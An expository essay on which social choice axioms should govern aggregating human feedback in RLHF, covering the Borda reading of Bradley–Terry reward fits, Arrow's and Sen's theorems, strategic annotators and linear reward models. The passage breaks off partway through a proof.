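# Which social choice axioms should govern the aggregation of human feedback for AI

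## What are the axioms, and which voting rule does AI training already use?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, for example by voting. In the eighteenth century Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a way of counting ranked ballots now called the Borda count, and the modern theory began with the economist Kenneth Arrow in the early 1950s. Theorists compare voting rules by axioms, which are conditions that a fair or sensible rule should meet. For example, one axiom requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Rules that meet one axiom often break another, and much of the research in the field is about which axioms a single rule can meet together.

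Developers of AI language models face a version of the same problem. They ask people, here called annotators, to judge a model's responses. Annotators disagree about politics, tone and how much caution a medical question calls for, but training needs a single objective. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should draw on social choice theory when they decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. The researchers expect this to produce fairer systems with fewer blind spots and wider acceptance, and they warn that developers who improvise will repeat mistakes that voting theorists understood long ago.

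### From disagreement to one reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer generates several responses to a prompt and asks an annotator to compare them. In the procedure that OpenAI researchers described in 2022, an annotator ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 paired comparisons.

The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function that gives each response y a number r(y). The standard statistical assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers y to z depends only on the difference of their rewards:

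P(y ≻ z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win, and a response with a one-point lead has a 73 percent chance of winning. In the last step, the developer trains the language model to score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr(y)) (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). When the constant β is large, even a small lead in reward shifts a lot of probability.

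We can treat the fitting step as estimation if responses have a true quality that annotators perceive with some error. More labels then bring the fitted rewards closer to the truth. This interpretation becomes a problem when annotators want different things. Suppose 60 percent of them always prefer a blunt reply and 40 percent always prefer a gentle one. The fit gives the blunt reply a lead of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, which is the same lead it would give if every annotator chose the blunt reply 60 percent of the time. In the first case, two groups disagree, and representing their preferences with one number settles the disagreement in some way, so the fit is an aggregation rule.

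Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean information that affects the labels but never reaches the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Poorer students then lose information they need to pay for college, for the sake of a small convenience to the majority. A better statistical fit doesn't help much. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that even if each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the mixture may not follow any single Bradley–Terry model.

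The effect also appears in real data. Siththaranjan's team trained reward models on a public dataset in which half the labels compare responses for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They tested each model on jailbreaks, prompts built to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The model trained on harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7 percent of these prompts, the model trained on helpfulness labels for 52.4 percent, and the model trained on both for 25.1 percent. The conflict here is between two sets of instructions, but the arithmetic is the same as for two groups of people.

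### The axioms

Six axioms come up often in this literature. Each is a property of an aggregation rule, a function that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking, winner or probability distribution.

- *Pareto efficiency*, or unanimity: if everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B. If every annotator prefers the summary that gets the date right, it must outrank the one that gets it wrong.
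- *Anonymity*: swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. A nurse and a student could exchange their rankings of five medical answers and the chatbot would come out the same.
- *Monotonicity*: moving the winner up on someone's ballot never makes it lose. A joke should not drop from first place because one more annotator came to find it funny.
- *Condorcet consistency*: a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, wins whenever one exists. If a majority prefers the cautious reply to each of its rivals in turn, the cautious reply must come first. A close relative, pairwise majority consistency, covers whole rankings: if the majority verdicts on all pairs form a ranking, the rule must return it.
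- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): the collective order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B. Whether the bulleted answer outranks the one in prose cannot hang on what annotators think of a third version in verse.
- *Independence of clones*: adding a near-copy of an option does not change how the other options fare. Say 52 percent of annotators prefer a recipe with meat to one without. If a reworded copy of the meat recipe splits its first places evenly, 26 to 26, a rule that counts only first places hands victory to the recipe that 52 percent liked less.

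Hardly anyone objects to Pareto efficiency, but some theorists would drop IIA, the condition most responsible for Arrow's impossibility result. Maskin argues in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that IIA is too strict because it prevents a rule from responding to how strongly people feel. Suppose one annotator ranks A first and B second, and another ranks B first and A last of ten. Under IIA, the rule must ignore the eight responses between B and A on the second ballot when comparing A and B. Maskin's weaker condition lets a rule use the number of options between A and B on each ballot, and he shows that Borda's rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with several widely accepted axioms. The argument has force, but the gap is a rough measure of feeling, and in AI training it also depends on which other responses the developer happened to include.

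### One set of ballots, three winners

An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the outcome depends on the voting rule. In it, 23 annotators rank three responses, A, B and C. Four submit the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The table shows how many annotators prefer the response in each row to the one in each column.

| | over A | over B | over C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
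| A | – | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| B | 11 | – | 13 | 24 |
| C | 15 | 10 | – | 25 |

On each ballot, the Borda count gives a response one point for every response ranked below it, so a response's total score is the sum of its row. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.

Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places. B has nine, A has eight and C has six, so C drops out. Four of C's ballots then pass to A and two to B, and A wins 12 to 11.

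A third rule, ranked pairs, starts from the head-to-head majorities. Here they form a majority cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The rule discards the narrowest majority, A over B, which leaves the order B, C, A, so B wins.

Anonymity and Condorcet consistency don't help choose among the three rules, because all three satisfy anonymity and no response beats both others. Any ranking has to overrule at least one majority. Ranked pairs overrules a one-vote majority. Instant runoff ranks A, B, C, which overrules the largest majority, 15 to 8. Borda ranks C, B, A, which overrules two narrow majorities, but its winner has the best overall record, since C loses one contest by three votes and wins the other by seven. There is a decent case for each rule, and the ballots alone do not settle which one to use.

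### Why a Bradley–Terry fit is a Borda count

A developer who fits a reward model never picks a voting rule, but fitting the model implicitly applies one, as a short derivation shows.

Fix a prompt. Let P(y ≻ z) now stand for the share of the population that prefers y to z, and let D(z) be the probability that z turns up as a candidate for comparison. With unlimited data, fitting a Bradley–Terry model means choosing rewards that minimise the loss

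L(r) = −Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. A given response y appears in this sum both as the preferred item and as the rejected one. Collecting both kinds of term, the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is

D(y) Σ D(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)],

with the sum now running over z. At the minimum this is zero, so

Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z) = Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

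The left side is the share of comparisons that y wins against a randomly drawn rival, which is its Borda score up to a change of scale. The right side depends on y only through r(y), and it increases with r(y) because σ is increasing. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The fitted model matches each response's average win rate but may mispredict how often one response beats another. In the example with 23 annotators, if developers compared each pair of the three responses equally often, the fitted rewards would be about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. The model would then predict that C beats B 51 percent of the time, although only 43 percent of the annotators prefer C to B.

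Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. They credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the statement closest to the modern one. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and tested it on artificial data with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone. Options above 0.8 were worth twice their number to half the population and nothing to the other half, so the average value kept rising with the number. The Borda score, however, dropped at 0.8, since an option just below that point won about 90 percent of its comparisons and one just above it won about 45 percent. The learned rewards followed the Borda score. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular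 method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same property.

The proof assumes that the developer knows the population's preference on every pair and that each response's reward can vary independently. A real reward model computes all rewards from shared parameters, which can break even Pareto efficiency. With independent rewards, the derivation holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones, so people need not choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* nevertheless lists a wrong Bradley–Terry assumption among the reasons why the Borda reading may fail. Its other two warnings seem sounder. Annotation pipelines may show some kinds of response more often than others, and different annotators may label different pairs, in which case the win rates do not describe any one population.

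The first of those warnings matters because the formula depends on D. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two groups of equal size and three responses. The first group's rewards for the three are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4. When the developer raises the third response's share of the comparisons from 2 to 4 percent, the first response replaces the second at the top of the ranking. Nobody's preferences have changed, and collecting more labels would not reverse the result. Shirali and colleagues also found this sensitivity in 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question about whether they would consider an electric car. A moderate change in how often each option served as a comparison changed the Borda winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts the choice of responses to show, along with the instructions, as part of "ballot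 design", and that seems right.

### What comes with Borda

A developer can also infer from the derivation which axioms to expect. In the idealised setting, Borda satisfies Pareto efficiency, anonymity and monotonicity, but it fails Condorcet consistency, IIA and independence of clones.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero et al., 2025) shows the first failure with five people and three colours. Two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. A majority ranks blue first, so blue beats each rival 3 to 2. But Borda gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins. Borda also fails IIA on these ballots, because removing green, which nobody ranks first, changes the winner from red to blue.

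Whether this is a defect depends on what one wants from a collective judgment. Borda favors broadly acceptable options, and red is nobody's last choice. The result can be a sensible compromise between groups or just a bland option. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups of readers, one that strongly wants long summaries, one that strongly wants short ones, and one that mildly prefers a medium length. The long and short versions tie for first place by average reward, but Borda puts the medium one narrowly ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that Borda generally gives extreme likes and dislikes less weight than averaging people's rewards does. That hurts the people with the most at stake in the Pell Grant case, but they note that elsewhere it may protect everyone from a small group with very strong preferences.

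Deployed systems may not follow Borda at all. When several annotators label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority label. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a Bradley–Terry fit to such labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. On the 23 ballots, each of the three responses wins one contest, so all three would get the same reward. Unlike Borda, Copeland is Condorcet consistent, so keeping only the majority label changes which axioms hold, even though it looks like data cleaning.

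They add that developers usually pay for one label per comparison, in which case the two rules coincide and the fit does find a Condorcet winner. That is true of the labels, but the "majority" on each pair is then a single annotator, who may disagree with most of the population, so the winner may not be the population's Condorcet winner.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make this choice openly. Their first proposal, reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), adds an explicit aggregation step to training and comes in two versions.

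In the simpler version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt in place of a single annotator. The developer picks a voting rule in advance, such as ranked pairs or Borda, to merge the jury's rankings into one, and the reward model trains on the merged ranking. This requires several annotators per prompt.

In the other version, aggregation happens later. The developer trains a model of individual preferences, which predicts a person's rating from the prompt, the response, and a description of that person (age, country, and any other features that seem relevant). The developer then draws up a large sample of descriptions that matches the people the system will affect, predicts a rating for each, and combines the ratings into the reward with an explicit formula.

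Their second proposal uses no numerical rewards. The predicted ratings serve as votes in a simulated election among candidate responses, and the language model is trained to imitate the winner. A more radical version would hold the election each time a user sends a prompt and return the winner directly. The election could also choose several responses to list in one reply, or produce a probability distribution over responses. All the simulated versions depend on the accuracy of the preference model. If it predicts a group's preferences poorly, the simulated votes will misrepresent that group, even under a good voting rule.

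They would judge each axiom by its relevance to the setting. Protection against people who vote twice under false names matters online but not at a faculty meeting where people raise their hands. Independence of clones may matter a good deal for chatbots, whose sampled responses are often nearly identical, but little for restaurants, which rarely are. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, likewise adapt the standard conditions to RLHF instead of using them unchanged. Halpern and colleagues give two reasons why adaptation is necessary. First, a reward model must generalise to responses, prompts and people outside the data, whereas an election has a fixed list of candidates. Second, the behaviour of the trained model is what finally matters, and good properties of the reward may be lost in the last training step.

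### Should every annotator count the same?

Anonymity rules out any weighting of voters. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that it belongs in AI training, although it looks like the least controversial axiom on the list after Pareto efficiency. They point out that some annotators have more experience or better ratings than others, and that some take their opinions from one another, so their ballots are not separate pieces of evidence. They leave open whether democratic norms carry over from elections to AI training.

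The reasons for weighting people unequally are strongest where a response can be right or wrong. If the question is whether a drug dose is safe, giving more weight to pharmacists, and less to five people who copied the same website, should make the reward more accurate. It is harder to say what expertise would count when the question is how a chatbot should talk about abortion. Shirali and colleagues favor equal weights for rewards in general. They argue that unequal weights need a strong justification, which they think is rare in practice.

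Anonymity also guarantees less than it seems to, because it applies only to people who hold ballots and doesn't determine who gets one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when the contractors who label data are unrepresentative, training optimises an implicit aggregation rule over that group instead of society's preferences. In the Pell Grant case, every user's label counts equally and the result is still lopsided. The version of RLCHF that samples descriptions of people to match the affected population would correct this, but only by making ballots non-interchangeable. If a rich annotator and a poor one swapped rankings, the predictions for rich and poor people would change, and so might the reward. A developer with unrepresentative annotators may have to give up anonymity among them to get something like equality among the people affected.

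A further reason for unequal weights is that some labels may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research showing that people answer questions they have no opinion about. They propose testing annotators for consistency and excluding or down-weighting responses that look arbitrary. In the data they examined, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency skews ratings in one direction, whereas random noise would be expected to leave the averages roughly unchanged, so the filter changes the outcome as well as cleaning the data.

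The filter can still be justified, since random labels have no claim to representation. But excluding someone is the same as giving them a weight of zero, and it should get the same scrutiny as any other weighting. Consistency is also an imperfect test, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pass it while answering a different question from the rest. Conitzer and colleagues worry that whoever has the power to correct feedback could use it to remove feedback they find inconvenient. Fixing the exclusion rule before collecting labels, and publishing it, would make that harder.

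## Do Arrow's and Sen's theorems make fair aggregation impossible?

Borda fails some of the axioms, and no other rule meets them all. Arrow proved that a few mild-looking conditions cannot all hold together, and in 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved a similar result about personal freedom. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied both theorems to RLHF and concluded that aligning one AI system with everybody is impossible. Both theorems are correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from them.

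### What Arrow proved

Arrow considered a finite group of people who each rank at least three options. A rule takes these rankings, and no other information, and returns a collective ranking. Arrow required Pareto efficiency and IIA, along with three further conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* also explains:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
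- *Social ordering*: the result is a complete ranking, possibly with ties, and contains no cycles.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever the others want.

No rule satisfies all five. Non-dictatorship is far weaker than anonymity because, as Mishra observes, a rule that gave all the power to two annotators could still be non-dictatorial.

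One of his examples helps explain why the conditions clash. Thirty percent of annotators rank three options 1, 2, 3, while 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Then 55 percent prefer 1 to 2, 75 percent prefer 2 to 3, and 70 percent prefer 3 to 1, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

A standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses ballots in this pattern. A group is decisive if the collective ranking always matches its members' ranking of any pair they agree on. Under Pareto efficiency, the whole population is decisive. Suppose the first two groups, 75 percent of the annotators, are also decisive together. They all put 2 above 3, so the collective ranking must too. If it also puts 1 above 3, it matches the 30 percent against everyone else on that pair. If it doesn't, it must put 2 above 1, which matches the 45 percent against everyone else. Under IIA, the collective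 ranking of that pair can't depend on the rest of the ballots, and a further step extends the result to all pairs. A smaller group is therefore decisive in either case, and repeating the argument shrinks the group to one person.

Reward models face part of the same problem because they score responses with numbers, which always form a ranking. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can agree with the majority on every pair only if there is no majority cycle. It also proves that any longer cycle contains three responses that form a cycle themselves, so checking triples is enough.

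### From "no rule" to "no unique rule"

Mishra takes Arrow's theorem to mean that there is "no unique voting rule" for training AI systems while treating annotators equally, but the theorem shows that no rule at all meets all of Arrow's conditions. If a rule only has to treat annotators equally, Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs all qualify, and no theorem is needed to see that they disagree. Adding other axioms can leave exactly one rule, as in Maskin's result about Borda.

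Mishra also seems to have swapped two results in the example. He writes that plurality, which counts only first places, selects option 1 and that majority rule selects option 2. But option 2 has the most first places, with 45 percent, so plurality selects it. Option 1 wins under instant runoff, because option 3 is eliminated and its supporters move to option 1, which then beats option 2 by 55 to 45. Pairwise majority rule selects nothing because of the cycle.

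His policy conclusion still holds after the correction. Two companies could collect the same preferences and still train different systems, so he wants developers to disclose their voting rule in the model card, a document that describes a model to its users. He thinks a single agreed rule would be simplest for users, but doesn't know how companies would agree on one. Disclosure is a good idea, but besides saying that it fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a developer would have to report which responses it compared and whether it merged labels by majority, since both affect the outcome.

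### Sen's theorem and private preferences

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began by objecting that majority decisions can be illiberal. If you want pink walls, society should let you have them even if most people would like your walls white. His condition of minimal liberalism lets each of at least two people decide between two options that differ only in that person's private affairs. He proved that no rule can satisfy minimal liberalism, Pareto efficiency and unrestricted domain while always leaving an option to choose. The proof assumes neither IIA nor a full collective ranking.

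Econlib retells Sen's example of Mr. Prude, Mr. Lewd and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, then to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. Each man has a protected choice over whether he reads the book himself. Prude's choice rules out Prude reading it, and Lewd's rules out nobody reading it. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, which rules out the last option.

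Mishra adapts this to two annotators and three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (output 1), that it is not (output 2), and that the matter is complicated (output 3). From best to worst, annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra lets B's preference settle both the choice between 1 and 3 and the choice between 2 and 3, and finds an inconsistency. Sen's condition requires two people to have protected choices, so the choice between 1 and 3 presumably belongs to A. Even then, these rankings don't produce an inconsistency. A's protected choice eliminates output 1 and B's eliminates output 3. Output 2 remains, and no unanimous preference rules it out, because A and B agree only that 3 is better than 1.

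The paradox appears if B ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3. A's protected choice still eliminates output 1, and B's still eliminates output 3. But now both annotators prefer 1 to 2, so Pareto efficiency eliminates output 2 and no output is left. B's ranking is odd, because B would rather see the chatbot make either flat statement, even the opposite of B's favourite, than hedge. The protected choices are odd too, because what a chatbot tells all its users about a party is hardly private to one annotator in the way that the colour of a bedroom is.

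Mishra infers that democratic training can respect the private preferences of at most one annotator, and that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. Sen proved only that no Pareto-efficient rule can guarantee two people this protection under all possible preferences. Under many actual preferences, including those Mishra printed, such a rule can protect both. The conflict arises only when people have strong wishes about each other's private affairs, as Prude and Lewd do.

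Mishra also concludes that developers should build narrowly aligned systems for particular groups or tasks instead of one system for everyone. The theorem gives this only limited support. If Prude and Lewd each control their own reading, Lewd reads the book, although both would rather Prude did. Separate systems would likewise put private choice ahead of unanimous preference. That seems acceptable when the unanimous preference is mostly about other people's business, and if users care only about their own systems, no conflict arises. But serving a smaller group doesn't avoid the theorems, because Sen's result needs only two people and Arrow's applies to any group whose members might rank three responses in any order.

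The better arguments for separate systems are practical. Conitzer and colleagues compare separate systems to diners who split up between restaurants so that a minority needn't eat somewhere they dislike. But they also point out that a national government may need one system for the whole country, and that several systems with different goals could come into conflict. Dai and Fleisig, in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, distinguish preferences that developers can personalise from judgments that must affect all users. A chatbot's tone is a preference, while whether it calls a party fascist is probably a judgment that must affect everyone. The drawback of personalising such judgments is that, as Halpern and colleagues warn, personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

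### Ways out of Arrow's theorem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most theorists no longer read Arrow's result as purely negative. They study what becomes possible when one of his conditions is dropped.

A developer could restrict the preferences that the rule has to handle. Suppose that responses lie on a line from most to least cautious, and that each annotator has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they are from it on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting then produces no cycles. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no arrangement of the options on a line makes the ballots of a three-way cycle fit this pattern. The assumption is plausible when annotators disagree only about caution, or only about length. It is much less plausible when they disagree about both, and a developer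 can't make their preferences fit it.

Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds even for rules that choose only a winner or a set of acceptable options. Such rules would otherwise suit a chatbot, which needs a good response but not an ordering of the bad ones. Those that keep IIA tend to concentrate power in a small group or give some people a veto. Rules that return a probability distribution do better. A standard reward model can't use either kind of rule, because it has to give every response a number.

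Ratings seem a more promising way around Arrow's theorem, since Arrow allowed only rankings as input. If annotators scored responses on a common scale, the average score would give a full ranking, respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator, and the order of A and B would depend only on their own scores. But annotators may use the scale differently, so that one person's 7 is another's 9. If the developer corrects for this by stretching each person's scores so that their favourite gets 10 and their least favourite gets 0, adding a third response can again change the order of A and B.

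Intensity is also hard to check. Maskin observes that we can test whether someone prefers x to y by offering the choice, but no comparable test exists for how much they prefer it. Halpern and colleagues are more hopeful. One comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, but in some models two per annotator are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, and response times carry further information. The developer must still decide how to combine the intensities. A response worth 2 to everyone ties on average with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, but it wins if the developer multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them.

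That leaves IIA, and Conitzer and colleagues regard weakening it as the main lesson of Arrow's theorem for ranked preferences. Standard RLHF already does this in the idealised case where it follows Borda. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, two people rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. Borda elects red by 7 points to blue's 6, but blue wins if green is removed. Arrow's condition concerns changes to the ballots, not removed options, but Borda violates that condition too. If the two people who ranked green second move it to last place, blue wins by 8 points to red's 7, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue.

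### Is Borda's violation of IIA a fault?

Maskin thinks the switch from red to blue is reasonable. The usual reason for requiring IIA is to prevent spoilers, which he illustrates with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump over Kasich over Rubio, 25 percent rank Rubio over Kasich over Trump, and 35 percent rank Kasich over Trump over Rubio. Trump gets the most first-place votes, although 60 percent of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first-place votes that Kasich would otherwise get.

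Maskin's weaker condition, which lets a rule also count how many options each voter places between two candidates, still prevents this. If Rubio's supporters move him from first place to last, he is not between Kasich and Trump before or after the move, so it cannot change the order of those two. In the colour example, by contrast, green takes no first places but lies between red and blue on two ballots, which suggests that those two people care more about the difference. Maskin proves that this inference is correct on average if we have no advance reason to treat the three options differently. Borda counts a gap of two places for each of the two red supporters, for a total of 4, and a gap of one place for each of the three blue supporters, for a total of 3.

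He also assumes a continuum of voters to prove that only Borda satisfies this condition and his other axioms. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finitely many voters by adding one axiom, which prevents small changes in preferences from having too large an effect. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) gives another finite version for more than three candidates. The other axioms matter more with exactly three candidates. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for that case that satisfy the weaker condition and several sensible requirements but are far from Borda.

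Another reasonable way of weakening IIA picks a different winner from the same five colour ballots. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combine their own version of IIA with five widely accepted axioms and arrive at Split Cycle, a method that discards the weakest majority in each cycle. The colour ballots contain no cycle, so it discards nothing and blue wins.

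Maskin's argument is weaker for reward models than for elections, because sampled responses often include near-copies. Suppose a sample contains red, blue and ten paraphrases of green. Two annotators rank red first, then the ten paraphrases, then blue. Twenty others rank blue first, then red, then the paraphrases. Red gains 11 points on blue from each of the two, or 22 in all, while blue gains one point on red from each of the twenty, or 20 in all, so red wins. The 11-point gap on the two ballots reflects how many paraphrases the model produced and is almost no evidence of how strongly those annotators prefer red to blue.

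### Do theorems about voting apply to reward models?

Dai and Fleisig argue that such theorems do not carry over directly. They point out that the standard theory assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who each rank all of them. With human feedback, each annotator judges only a few responses, different annotators judge different ones, and the results must generalise to new responses. Some axioms, such as the requirement that a rule never produce a tie, then lose their clear meaning, and others need rewriting. Their version of unanimity requires that if everyone in the population would prefer one response to another by more than some margin, the preferred response's reward must be higher by more than that margin, even when the response is new and the people were never asked about it.

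However, translating an axiom can change what it requires. Their version of Condorcet consistency uses the average difference in reward between two responses. Suppose three people prefer blue to red by 1 point and two prefer red to blue by 3 points. A majority prefers blue, but the average favors red. A reward model that ranks red above blue could therefore satisfy the new axiom but violate the original.

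Having infinitely many possible responses doesn't remove Arrow's problem either. Dai and Fleisig describe each response by a list of numerical features and each person's reward as a weighted sum of them. With a single feature, people can only want more or less of it, so no cycle arises. With two features, people can rank three responses in all six possible orders unless the responses lie on a straight line. Arrow's theorem then applies on those three responses to any rule that uses only these rankings, however many other responses exist.

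They rightly reject what they call a naive interpretation of the theorem, that democracy based on direct public input is untenable. They instead ask which properties matter for a given decision. They cite the political theorist David Miller's view that Borda often works well but that key normative decisions may call for majority rule. Under that view, a developer might accept Borda for explanations of a maths problem but want a different rule for answers about conspiracy theories.

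### When annotators misreport

Everything so far assumes that annotators report their real preferences, but they sometimes have a reason not to. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win, any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings and never rewards a false ballot is a dictatorship. Borda is easy to manipulate. In the colour example, if two of blue's three supporters falsely rank green above red, red falls to 5 points and blue wins with 6.

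Evaluators can manipulate ratings in a different way. Conitzer and colleagues imagine that one evaluator thinks a response deserves a 3 and two others rate it 6. If all three are honest, the average is 5. By reporting 0, the first evaluator can lower the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 they want. The median stays at 6 either way. Under the median, misreporting never helps an evaluator who only wants the result to be closer to their honest rating.

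The median protects the score of a single response from strategic rating, but training depends on comparisons between responses, and annotators may care more about which response wins than about each response's score. Suppose one annotator honestly rates response A at 8 and response B at 7. The other two annotators both give A a 6, and they give B a 5 and a 9. B wins with a median of 7 against A's 6. If the first annotator rates B at 0 instead, B's median drops to 5 and A, which that annotator prefers, wins.

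*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for AI training and proves that two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators are open to manipulation. In a case constructed for one of these methods, a single annotator makes the trained system almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The paper also uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k annotators, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case.

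Their remedy is to fit a separate reward model for each annotator, take the median of each parameter, and train on a cautious estimate of the result. If the system can vary each feature independently, an annotator gains little by lying, and the possible gain shrinks as each person labels more examples. The method needs a lot of data, since their bound on the welfare loss approaches zero only if the number of labels per annotator grows faster than the square of the number of annotators.

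Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less pressing when there are very many responses and the output is a score. They cite work on a simpler classification task in which about 10 percent of the evaluators had to coordinate to change the outcome substantially. This is compatible with the finding of Kleine Buening and colleagues about a single saboteur, which describes a worst case. But in a forty-person annotation team, 10 percent is four people, who may well know each other, and that would make it easier for them to coordinate.

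## Can a learned reward respect unanimous and majority preferences?

A Bradley–Terry fit with a separate reward for each response ranks responses as Borda count does and never reverses a unanimous preference. Real reward models compute all rewards from shared parameters, so raising one response's reward changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that such a model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

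### Rewards as weighted sums

Like Dai and Fleisig, they describe each response by a list of features x and compute its reward as a weighted sum, the dot product

r(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d.

Training chooses the weights θ. Ge and colleagues assume that each annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum, with weights of their own.

A linear reward can produce only some rankings of responses. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight reverses the order. No weight produces the other four rankings, including the two that put the middle response first. With d features, a linear reward can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses, provided their feature vectors are affinely independent.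 A model with thousands of features can therefore put a handful of responses to one prompt in any order. The restriction still matters because the same weights have to be used for every prompt.

Ge and colleagues' main negative result is that a linear reward fitted by minimising a convex loss can violate both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. The Bradley–Terry loss and most common alternatives are convex. Collecting more data does not prevent these violations, because the proof already assumes that every annotator ranks every response.

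### How a fit reverses a unanimous preference

The proof uses three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and a near-copy of each, a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′ = (−ε, δε), where ε is tiny and δ is between 0 and 1. Suppose two thirds of the annotators rank them a, a′, b, b′, c′, c from best to worst, and the other third rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. The two groups agree that c′ is better than c but disagree about the other fourteen pairs.

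Leave out the copies for a moment. Two thirds of the annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c, so the fit spaces the three rewards evenly. The gap t between neighbours must make a's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

σ(t) + σ(2t) = 2/3 + 2/3, which gives t ≈ 0.47.

Since a and b differ by one unit of the first feature, the first weight must be 0.47. Since b and c differ by one unit of each feature, the second weight must be 0. Adding the copies repeats each of these comparisons four times, which leaves the best weights unchanged. It also adds three comparisons between a response and its own copy, but these hardly affect the loss because the two rewards are almost equal under any moderate weights. For small ε, the fitted weights therefore stay close to (0.47, 0). The reward of c′ is then about −0.47ε, so c, whose reward is 0, ranks above it.

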